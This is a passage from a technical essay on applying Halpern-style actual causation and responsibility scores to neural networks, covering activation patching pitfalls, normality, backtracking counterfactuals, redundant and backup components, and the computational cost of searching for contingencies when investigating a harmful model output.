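The intervention prevents the harm on both harmful inputs, so the original activation passes the but-for test and scores 1 on each. On the first input, however, the output becomes safe only because of $n_3$, which never fires on a real input, so the test does not show how the network normally reaches a safe answer. On the second input, the altered activation is also unnatural, but it puts the three neurons in the same state as safe input 1.

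Grant and colleagues suggest two safeguards. The first checks whether any neuron fires that never fires on real inputs, which correctly separates these two cases. The second moves the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural safe ones and runs the network again. In both cases, that mixture is the average in the last row, which produces a harmful output. This safeguard would therefore reject the second result too, even though it used an ordinary pathway. The last row also shows a risk of mean ablation, since the average of two safe activations can produce a harmful output.

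A hidden pathway can also change the network's behaviour later. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third possible output and a number that represents the context. After the intervention on harmful input 1, the third output appears when that number exceeds 0.75, whereas with natural activations it would have to exceed 1.25. An investigator who tests a single context may miss the difference. This is less of a problem for a verdict about one token, where the context is fixed, than for a long answer, in which each token adds to the context, or for an engineer who wants to apply the same change to every user's conversations.

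### Training interventions to stay realistic

Grant and colleagues also propose a way to reduce divergence in distributed alignment search. The algorithm under test says which variable values an exchange should produce. They average natural activations that already have those values to get a target, $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$, and penalise the altered activation $\hat h$ for differing from it in position or direction:

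$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat h - h_{\mathrm{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat h \cdot h_{\mathrm{CL}}}{\|\hat h\|\,\|h_{\mathrm{CL}}\|}$$

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small amount of this penalty to the usual training loss brought the altered activations closer to the natural ones without lowering the method's accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained on a version of the penalty alone. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Alignments with less divergence also worked better on classes left out of training, where differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy.

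This is encouraging, but it would be hard to use on the painkiller answer. The target requires a high-level algorithm, which investigators still lack for medical advice. The target is also an average, which can behave differently from the activations that went into it, as in the last row of the table. Grant and colleagues warn that hidden pathways may remain even after the divergence is reduced.

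### From dormant pathways to inflated effects

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching one direction can change a network's output even if the network never uses that direction to carry the concept being studied.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between two prompts, but later layers don't use it. The output equals the second coordinate, which is the same on both prompts. Let the activation be (0, 0) on the prompt under investigation and (2, 0) on the other. Copying the whole activation from the other prompt leaves the output at 0. Copying only the part along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the activation (1, 1), and the output becomes 1. This happens because the diagonal direction mixes the two coordinates, so copying a difference in the first also changes the second.

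Using distributed alignment search, Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had considered almost irrelevant to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that they judged to be genuine. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations could count as illusions by this standard. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

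*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a way to measure this problem by comparing the effect of each learned direction with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place. It proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the example, copying the part along the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives the activation (1, −1) and an output of −1. The two effects, 1 and −1, add up to 0, the effect of copying everything. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction.

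This happens often in practice. In a small language model used to classify film reviews, patching one learned direction in the final internal state changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input. The usual training loss rewards larger effects without limit. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared, and they found the same pattern across fourteen models. In earlier layers, directions trained with the usual loss also had effects at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. These results support Wu and colleagues' point about training, but also confirm that a successful patch can be misleading.

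An investigator who trains a direction to prevent one harmful answer may well find one. That direction would score 1 under either version of the responsibility formula, because the rest of the activation doesn't respond to the patch and so leaving it unchanged doesn't count as a contingency. An easy check is to copy the whole activation from the same source. If the harmful answer persists, the direction's score depends on combining two runs in a way that may never occur naturally.

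### Ranking alternatives by normality

Chockler and Halpern's list of allowable settings could exclude such combinations, but nobody can write out a list for tens of thousands of neurons, and the hospital example showed that a fixed list wouldn't be enough anyway. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, develop Halpern's alternative, the normality ranking. They call a complete assignment of values to the variables a world, and add one requirement to part (a) of AC2:

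$$s_{X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w'} \succeq s_{\text{actual}}$$

In the world on the left, which they call a witness, the outcome does not occur, and $\succeq$ means "at least as normal as". Halpern earlier ranked all worlds on a single scale, but the newer ranking allows two worlds to be incomparable, and then neither can serve as a witness against the other.

In one of their examples, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The equations have the same form as those of the forest fire, so the original definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival. The witness is a world where the assassin adds the poison and the bodyguard doesn't add the antidote. If poisoning is less normal than not poisoning, that world can't serve as a witness, and the antidote is no longer a cause. Investigators of a network could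 similarly make an irrelevant unit look decisive by introducing a threat that wasn't there.

Halpern and Hitchcock also rank causes by how normal their best witnesses are. They call this quite different in spirit from the degree of responsibility, which counts changes. An investigator could combine the two by counting changes only in witnesses that are normal enough.

What makes one set of activations more normal than another is less clear. Normality could be measured by how often the activations occur on real inputs, but then the standard would depend on how unusual the incident was. If an attacker used a string of random symbols, the network's actual state might be so rare that almost any alternative would be legitimate, while far fewer would be for an ordinary question. More units could then count as causes of the harmful output simply because the input was unusual.

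Halpern and Hitchcock also allow norms of proper functioning. If a refusal feature is supposed to activate when someone asks about a lethal dose, a world in which it activates is more normal in this sense, even if it rarely does. This fits the purpose of an investigation better, but someone has to choose the norms. In another of their examples, a neighbour fails to water someone's flowers and the flowers die. Philosophers hold at least four views on whether the neighbour caused the flowers to die, and Halpern and Hitchcock can accommodate all four by changing the ranking. They add that people can defend or criticise a ranking with reasons, as lawyers do.

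### Values that some input would produce

Ko's realizability condition is more objective than a ranking, because investigators can look for an input that produces the replacement value. Ko suspects that even activations copied from other inputs may not meet the condition, because the incident itself might never have produced them. Ko thinks steering towards safe behaviour is more likely to produce realistic activations, though it does not guarantee them.

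The condition also applies only to the replacement value. In the disc example, each neuron's value in the patched activation satisfies it, but no real input produces the pair. Requiring the whole activation to be one that a real input produces would fix this, but that requirement is extremely strict for a language model. The possible inputs are strings of text, so the activations they produce are separate points, and changing one unit by hand will rarely produce exactly another of those points. Investigators would have to accept activations that are close enough to natural ones and choose how to measure closeness. Grant and colleagues use several measures, including the distance to a flat surface fitted through the nearest natural activations.

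If investigators required a whole layer's activations to exactly match those from another prompt, they could not test individual units. Replacing the whole layer just reproduces the other prompt's answer, so it can't show which unit was responsible.

### Changing the input instead

Backtracking counterfactuals change the background conditions and leave the network's equations alone, so every resulting state is realistic. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) defines them formally and uses a firing squad to illustrate how they differ from interventions. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, and riflemen A and B both shoot the prisoner. What would have happened if A had not shot?

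If an intervention stops A, B still shoots and the prisoner dies. On the backtracking reading, A always obeys, so A could have held fire only if the captain had not signalled and the court had not ordered the execution. Then B would not have shot either, and the prisoner would have lived.

For the painkiller answer, a backtracking investigator would ask how the prompt would have had to differ for a certain latent to stay inactive. This could help identify the part of the prompt that activated it. But many prompts would usually leave the latent inactive, and some of them might still lead to a dangerous dose. von Kügelgen and colleagues handle this with a probability distribution that favours background conditions close to the actual ones, so the result depends on what counts as close.

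Backtracking also can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it. For example, a drummer might beat a drum whenever the captain signals the firing squad. If the drummer had been silent, the captain would not have signalled and the prisoner would have lived, so by this test the drum matters as much as the rifles. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models that give the same values in every context also give the same backtracking answers, whether $X$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X$ or something else causes both. They recommend backtracking for diagnosis, alongside interventions. It can't replace interventions in a responsibility score, because a latent that only detects talk of painkillers would look as important as the units that determined the dose.

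### Freezing a backup means forcing a state

The hardest conflict arises when a cause has a backup. Only a run with the backup held inactive can reveal the cause, but the network on its own would never leave the backup inactive when the cause is disabled. Ko concedes this about the robot example. In that example, the realizability condition doesn't exclude the decisive run, because it applies to the suppressor's new value but not to the drive's frozen value.

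A smaller example shows how much depends on this. Let $q$ be 1 on prompts about a dangerous subject and 0 on all others. A primary unit $p$ responds to $q$, and a backup $b$ makes up for whatever $p$ fails to supply:

$$p = 0.9q, \qquad b = \max(0,\ 0.9q - p)$$

The output is harmful if $p + b$ is at least 0.5. In the incident, $q$ is 1, $p$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0. Setting $p$ to 0 raises $b$ to 0.9, so the harm remains. If the investigator also holds $b$ at 0, the harm disappears. But real prompts produce only two states, the one in the incident and the one in which all three variables are 0, so no real prompt gives $q = 1$ with both $p$ and $b$ at 0.

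| Runs that count | Original score of $p$ | Modified score of $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1 | 1/2 |
| The harmless run must occur on a real prompt | 1/2 | 0 |
| The matching run with $p$ active must also occur on a real prompt | 0 | 0 |

The second row corresponds to the normality requirement, where "normal" means that a real prompt produces the state. Under the original definition, changing $q$ to 0 as the contingency still gives a suitable witness. With $q$ at 0, the output is harmful if $p$ stays at 0.9 and harmless if $p$ is 0, so $p$ becomes decisive after one change. The modified definition doesn't allow this, because its contingencies can't give $q$ a new value. The third row corresponds to allowable settings, which must be acceptable with the candidate cause at either value. No real prompt gives $q = 0$ with $p = 0.9$, so $p$ is no longer a cause under either definition.

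Meanwhile $q$ scores 1 in every row, since changing it alone prevents the harm and leads to a state that real prompts produce. Requiring more realistic activations therefore shifts responsibility from the unit that produced the harm towards the variable that recorded the subject of the prompt. An engineer learns little from this, because the company can't stop users from asking about dangerous subjects.

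Requiring realistic activations can also assign responsibility to a backup. In the rock-throwing example, if the investigator rules out Billy's impossible miss, the modified definition gives him a score of 1/2, although his rock never touched the bottle.

A better compromise is to check whether the components that respond to the frozen run receive realistic combinations of values. In the example, the output depends only on $p$ and $b$, which are both 0 on every harmless prompt, so the frozen run gives the final step the same values it normally receives when there is no harm. Only a component that also read $q$ would receive a new combination. In a transformer, many later components read the same residual stream, so investigators would have to check whether the frozen run activates neurons that are inactive on real prompts. If it does, a hidden pathway may have prevented the harm, and the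 score is weak evidence.

The number of frozen units is also worth reporting, because each one can move the run further from what actually happened. The modified score reflects this to some extent, but the original score doesn't. Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a more flexible approach that allows changes to the background conditions and the equations, and weights each change by its plausibility. An investigator could use it to make a frozen backup count against a verdict without excluding it, but would have to justify the weights.

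## Redundant components and the cost of the search

Investigators need to freeze backups and search for contingencies only if the network is redundant. Without redundancy, changing any one cause would have prevented the harmful output, so testing components one at a time would find every cause, and each would score 1. If several components could each have produced the harm without the others, investigators have to test combinations, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of components.

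### Overdetermination, preemption and surplus

Overdetermination occurs when several causes are each enough to produce an outcome, as when lightning and a match both reach a dry forest. In a network, two neurons might each be enough to push the output past the harm threshold. Preemption occurs when one cause produces the outcome and stops another from doing so, as when Suzy's rock shatters a bottle before Billy's can hit it. In a network, this could be a main unit with a backup that takes over only if the main unit fails.

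A threshold alone can create overdetermination. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is. If it takes 50, either company's pollutant was enough by itself, so neither is a but-for cause.

A harm condition sets a threshold, as a lethal dose does. In the original three-unit network, each unit's effect on the sum is easy to measure, but the sum exceeds the threshold by more than any one unit contributes. An investigator can detect this surplus by adding up the single effects. Redundancy is harder to detect when other units mask a unit's effect, either because they have already saturated whatever it feeds into or because they take over its function when it is removed. The single effects then don't show what would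 happen if several units changed together.

### What single ablations miss

Mueller argued in 2024 that interpretability research was systematically missing redundant causes. Suppose two neurons feed a third, and either alone can bring the third close to its maximum activation. Removing one barely lowers that activation, so an experimenter who ablates neurons one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Redundant neurons can also have different functions. For example, one might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, with both feeding a unit that predicts the names of countries.

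In cases of preemption, Mueller expects ablation to find the main unit but to miss the backup until someone removes the main unit. But if the backup compensates fully, removing the main unit leaves the output unchanged, and the experimenter misses both.

Mueller argues that these puzzles about yes-or-no events also apply to networks, even though networks involve continuous quantities and a cause can have a partial effect. A group of units with similar effects is still hard to find by changing one member at a time. Researchers also usually keep only the components whose effects exceed some cut-off, which turns the continuous measurements back into a list of causes and non-causes. He also argues against accepting a few missed causes, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would not be random.

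Mueller also conceded that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference. This concession matters for masking but not for surplus, because the effects in the three-unit network add up exactly and still no unit is a but-for cause of the harm.

### Causes cannot be traced link by link

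Mueller also warns that dependence is not transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose unit $A$ detects a question about doses and switches on both a refusal unit $R$ and an override unit $O$. The output is harmful unless $R$ is on and $O$ is off. In the incident, all three were on. Switching off $O$ would have prevented the harm, and $O$ was on only because $A$ was. But if $A$ had been off, $R$ would have been off too, and the output would still have been harmful. An investigator who worked backwards from the output, one link at a time, would wrongly conclude that the harm depended on $A$.

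Contingencies make this worse, because holding a component fixed can reveal a cause that has a backup but can also create a cause that most people would reject. If the investigator holds $R$ on while switching $A$ off, the override disappears and the refusal remains, so $A$ counts as a cause. Its score is 1 under the original formula and 1/2 under the modified one. Halpern discusses a variant of the antidote example in which the assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote. All three versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, and he relies on the normality ranking to exclude it.

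Dependence does carry through a chain from $A$ to $B$ to an outcome if $A$ can bring about every value of $B$ and every path from $A$ to the outcome passes through $B$. Mueller thinks neurons and attention heads will rarely meet these conditions, because each has many inputs and there are many routes around it. Requiring every component to affect the output can also hide a component's causes. Earlier work on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, had found a feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but the feature appeared to have no inputs. When Mueller searched for causes of the feature's own activation, he found earlier features that detect numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

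### Evidence of overdetermination since 2024

The most direct evidence comes from 32 cases across three models in which Yavuz patched 12 neurons to make the model prefer a wrong answer, such as "Simba" over "Scar". Patching all 12 reversed the preference in 28 cases, whereas patching 12 random neurons never did. Patching a single neuron was enough in only 8. Yavuz had tested 300 neurons individually in each case, and the 12 included the six strongest. So in the other 24 cases, none of the 300 was a but-for cause of the original preference with that replacement.

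Most of this redundancy looks like surplus. A subset's effect was close to a fixed fraction, about 0.8, of the sum of its neurons' single effects, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted noticeably. Masking would have made the joint effects larger than the sum. But Yavuz chose the neurons for their measured or estimated single effects, which would tend to exclude neurons whose effects were masked.

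In 17 of the 28 cases, Yavuz found two sets of neurons with no member in common that could each reverse the preference. This does not make the preference overdetermined. In a 6–5 election, any one of the six winning voters could have reversed the result because it was not overdetermined. Separate sets give an engineer a choice of repairs. They were more common when the model was less confident, appearing in 13 of the 15 less confident cases and 4 of the 13 more confident ones, much as more voters have the power to change a close election. But Yavuz chose the dividing line between the two groups after seeing some of the results.

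Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, look for overdetermination by describing connections as logic gates. In an OR gate, either of two inputs is enough to activate the next component. In an AND gate, both are necessary. In what they call an ADDER gate, the contributions add up. They distinguish the gates with two experiments:

- Noising starts from the original run and replaces activations with ones from a contrasting prompt. Replacing one input breaks an AND gate but not an OR gate.
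- Denoising starts from the contrasting run and inserts activations from the original. Inserting one input activates an OR gate but not an AND gate.

A connection that matters only in the denoising experiment is therefore probably part of an OR gate. Chen and colleagues report that OR gates in language models typically join backup paths for the same function. This partly supplies what Mueller found missing. However, if one experiment uses a stricter cut-off than the other, the method can misclassify ordinary additive connections as OR or AND gates.

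Redundancy may also grow with model size and training. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) looks for the smallest group of attention heads whose joint ablation destroys a model's ability to copy text. The group had one or two heads in small models early in training and three in larger models at the end. If the smallest group for a harmful output also had three heads, and ablation were the only permitted change, each of those heads would score 1/3.

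Some circuits may have little redundancy. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a circuit, a set of connected components, that distinguishes living from non-living things. The researchers removed the circuit, ran the same search on what was left, and found almost no replacement in any of four models. They acknowledge that a backup could be too spread out for that search to find, or could appear only with different data.

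*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity. Removing two related features together had 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 59%. The paper calls this redundancy because the features carry overlapping information, but it is the reverse of masking. The first removal already causes most of the combined effect, so ablating one feature at a time would find these features easily.

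### Backup heads and counterweights

Researchers reported earlier evidence of preemption in 2022, when they found backup heads in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes something similar for whole layers. After an experimenter disabled one attention layer while a model was recalling a fact, another attention layer increased its effect. The paper calls this surprising because models never undergo such damage in normal use, so the capacity to compensate seems a waste of parameters.

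*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how often the rest of a model compensates for a removed attention head, using Pythia-1B and a million tokens of its training text. It compared each head's direct contribution to the correct token's score with how far that score fell when the head's activation was replaced. If the head contributed 1 but replacing it lowered the score by only 0.3, the rest of the model had made up 0.7. The model partly compensated for many heads in later layers, but removing them usually still caused a small, measurable drop.

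*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of masking in a real language model, GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". Removing the three main heads lowered the model's average preference for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

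When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and froze the backups at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7. The backups therefore mattered, but the model still preferred the correct name on average. If "Mary" were the harmful answer, even this contingency would usually not make the main heads a cause, and the investigator would have to change or freeze more units.

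Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups wait for a failure and then switch on. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1, its normal value, through 0 to −1, the value for the opposite verdict. They then measured the contribution $E_r$ of other parts of the network to the verdict. A backup that switches on would stay flat and then rise, but most of the parts followed a straight line:

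$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part's contribution when the core signal is absent, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the part responds to that signal. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the part is a counterweight: it opposes the verdict less as the core signal weakens, and may end up supporting it. Of 81 parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each part's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

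This fits Gong and colleagues' results. The backups were already contributing 0.57 before the main heads failed, and their response grew gradually as more main heads were removed, whereas a switch would have produced a sudden jump.

The investigator has to freeze the compensating unit whether it is a backup that switches on or a counterweight that is already active. Suppose a main unit $p$ has the value 2, a counterweight has the value $c = 0.8 - 0.5p$, and the output is harmful if $p + c$ is at least 0.5. In the incident, $c$ is −0.2 and the total is 1.8. Setting $p$ to 0 raises $c$ to 0.8, so the harm remains. Freezing $c$ at −0.2 while setting $p$ to 0 removes the harm, so $p$ has a modified score of 1/2, the same as with a backup that switched on.

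The dispute matters more for finding the units to freeze. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every one-unit measurement of the intact network. A counterweight is not dormant, and Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the strength of its response from the network's weights, by checking how closely the direction the core neuron writes matches the direction the counterweight reads. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Investigators might therefore be able to list likely counterweights before running any ablations.

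### How hard the problem is in general

Given a list of units and their permitted values, a computer could in principle find every score by trying every contingency. If each of $n$ other units can be left alone or zeroed, there are $2^n$ combinations to try. To determine whether a more efficient method could always avoid this exponential growth, theorists place the problem in a complexity class.

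A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a completed sudoku. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and most computer scientists doubt that any method solves every instance of them quickly. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains problems that seem harder still, because even checking a proposed solution can mean ruling out exponentially many possible counterexamples. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues compare the versions of the definition in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014), as does Halpern in his own work.

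| Version of the definition | Is this single event a cause? | Is this group of events a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Original, variables with two values | NP-complete | Causes are always single events |
| Original, variables with any number of values | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | Causes are always single events |
| Updated in 2005 | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | $D_2^P$-complete |
| Modified in 2015 | NP-complete | $D_1^P$-complete |

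The original definition takes a lot of computation to check because part (b) requires the harm to persist whichever of the other variables return to their actual values. The modified definition has no part (b), so an investigator can check a proposed contingency with one run of the network. The $D$ classes combine two tasks because the investigator has to show that a group passes the test and that no smaller group within it does.

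Calculating the degree of responsibility adds little computation to these searches. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues describe a binary search that repeatedly checks whether the score is at least some value, halving the range of possible scores each time. For a model with 1,000 variables, about ten checks are enough. Most of the computation goes into the checks themselves, each of which is as hard as deciding whether something is a cause.

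These results describe the worst case over all possible models, and responsibility is much easier to compute in some models. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* identifies special cases in which the computation is feasible in practice. The largest contributors' scores are also easy to compute when there is a surplus whose effects simply add. Suppose the harm disappears once a total falls by at least 2, and zeroing four units lowers it by 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Zeroing the three largest contributors prevents the harm, but zeroing any two units does not, so those three each score 1/3. The fourth unit scores 0 because any group that includes it and prevents the harm would also do so without it.

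### An exact search over 28 inputs

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, by Strobel, Azeem and Leue, shows how far an exact search can currently go. Their algorithm, published in August 2026, finds every cause of a network's prediction under the modified definition, along with a smallest contingency for each. It looks for causes only among the network's inputs, which have two possible values each and may depend on one another. It works as follows:

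1. Choose a candidate cause, starting with single features and moving on to larger groups, and switch it to its other value. Skip any group that contains a cause already found.
2. Leave every other feature undecided between two roles. It can respond naturally to the change, or the contingency can hold it at its actual value.
3. Calculate a lower and an upper bound on the network's output that cover all of these possibilities at once.
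4. If the outcome persists throughout that range, discard all the possibilities. If it persists nowhere in the range, record a cause.
5. If the range includes both results, settle the role of one undecided feature, treat the two resulting cases separately and return to step 3.

This method is called branch and bound. In the paper's example, a network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, and the bank classes any score of at least 0.5 as high risk. Switching off "high expenses" lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause on their own. Switching off "negative cash flow" lowers the score below 0.5 only if the contingency also holds "unsecured exposure" at its actual value. The modified responsibility scores are therefore 1 for high expenses and 1/2 for negative cash flow.

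Each feature can belong to the candidate cause, to the contingency or to neither, so $n$ features give up to $3^n$ combinations, or about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ for 28 features. Trying every combination stopped being feasible after 20 features. The algorithm finished all nine 28-feature test cases within the 180-second limit per case, in a median of 34.5 seconds. With 30 features, a third of the cases ran out of time, and with 34, all of them did.

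Restricting the search to causes with at most eight features allowed it to finish almost all cases with up to 38 features. But in tests of the unrestricted search, only 59.4% of the causes were that small.

None of this gives a score to a neuron or a latent. The hidden layers are used only to calculate the bounds, which may be why increasing their size from 96 to 8,160 units had little effect on the running time. An investigator could try the same method on a few internal units, with one permitted replacement for each. However, such bounds usually widen from layer to layer, and in a large language model they would probably become too wide to rule anything out. Strobel and colleagues leave continuous values as an open problem.

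### From 28 inputs to two million latents

OpenAI's autoencoder has about two million latents, which form about $2 \times 10^{12}$ pairs. Without useful bounds, an investigator would have to run the model for each pair. At 1,000 runs per second, this would take 63 years, and it would cover only contingencies with one change. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form only 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so an investigator could test all of these combinations.

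The simplest way to shorten the search is to limit it to a shortlist of units. Twenty units with one replacement each give about a million combinations. Zeroing a latent that is already inactive changes nothing, so an investigator could start with the latents that were active in the incident. However, this would leave out any inactive backup that the investigator needed to freeze. Shortlists based on gradients have a more general weakness. According to Chen and colleagues' analysis, a straight-line estimate in a noising experiment misses OR gates entirely, because neither input has an effect while the other is present.

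Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation gives a better shortlist once the investigator suspects a main unit. It measures the effect of removing each of the other units, both with the suspected unit present and with it absent, and ranks them by how much their effects grow in its absence. The number of runs rises in proportion to the number of units, not the number of pairs. In GPT-2 small, the method distinguished the eight known backup heads from the others with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network. When the researchers removed three wrong heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40.

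Results beyond that well-studied case were weaker. In four groups of experiments on GPT-2 small, the ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with the repair each head performed. In eight other models, the heads it selected always did better than random ones, but in three models they did no better than an obvious alternative, the next-strongest heads of the same type.

Greedy search doesn't require the investigator to start with a suspected unit. The investigator finds the unit whose removal weakens the harm most, keeps it removed, and repeats this until the harm disappears. Restoring the removed units one by one then shows which removals were unnecessary. Mueller recommends greedy search as a reasonable compromise, but masking can make it fail. Suppose the output is $\max(x, y) + a + b + c$, with $x$ and $y$ at 1.5 and the other three at 0.4, and any output of at least 1.6 is harmful.

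| Units set to zero | Output | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | Yes |
| $x$ | 2.7 | Yes |
| $a$ | 2.3 | Yes |
| $a$ and $b$ | 1.9 | Yes |
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 1.5 | No |
| $x$ and $y$ | 1.2 | No |

Greedy search removes $a$, $b$ and $c$ and stops. It correctly gives each of them a score of 1/3, but never finds $x$ and $y$, which each score 1/2. Conditional co-ablation would reveal $y$ immediately if the investigator suspected $x$, but the effects of removing components one at a time give no reason to suspect it.

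Random sampling can find such pairs by removing many units at once. If each run removes a random 1% of two million latents, about one run in 10,000 will remove both members of a given pair. When a run prevents the harm, the investigator can restore half of the removed latents, check whether the harm returns and keep dividing, much as ReX divides an image. A few dozen further runs could isolate a pair among 20,000 latents, provided that restoring a latent never helps prevent the harm. Counterweights violate that assumption, and removing 20,000 latents may damage the answer for unrelated reasons.

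Different searches may also return different lists of units. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that when the inputs vary, a search algorithm finds circuits that differ in structure but can replace one another. An investigator should therefore repeat an approximate search from different starting points before treating a unit missing from one list as irrelevant.

### Why a successful search gives only a lower bound

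Chockler and Halpern define the score by the smallest contingency, which an approximate search can't guarantee finding. If the search finds a valid contingency with four changes, the original score is at least 1/5. If a smaller one exists, the score is 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 or 1. Finding no contingency doesn't show that the score is 0, so a company can't clear a component just by reporting that result.

Even the lower bound can fail if the model leaves out an important variable. Billy's throw lost its score of 1/2 once the model recorded which rock hit the bottle. In the same way, a unit that seems to share responsibility with others on a shortlist may lose it when the investigator adds an omitted component. The modified definition avoids this problem when only the suspected unit is changed and the contingency only freezes others, because a single event has no smaller part that could be the real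 cause.

To prove that a score is low, an investigator has to rule out the smaller contingencies. Suppose the investigator suspects one latent out of two million and uses the modified score with one replacement value for each latent. A single run can show that the latent is not a but-for cause, so its score is at most 1/2. To show that the score is at most 1/3, the investigator has to test the suspected latent with each other latent in turn, once with the other latent changed and once with it frozen. That takes about four million runs, or a little over an hour at 1,000 runs per second. Showing that the score is at most 1/4 requires testing every pair of other latents in the same way, which would take about 250 years at the same speed.
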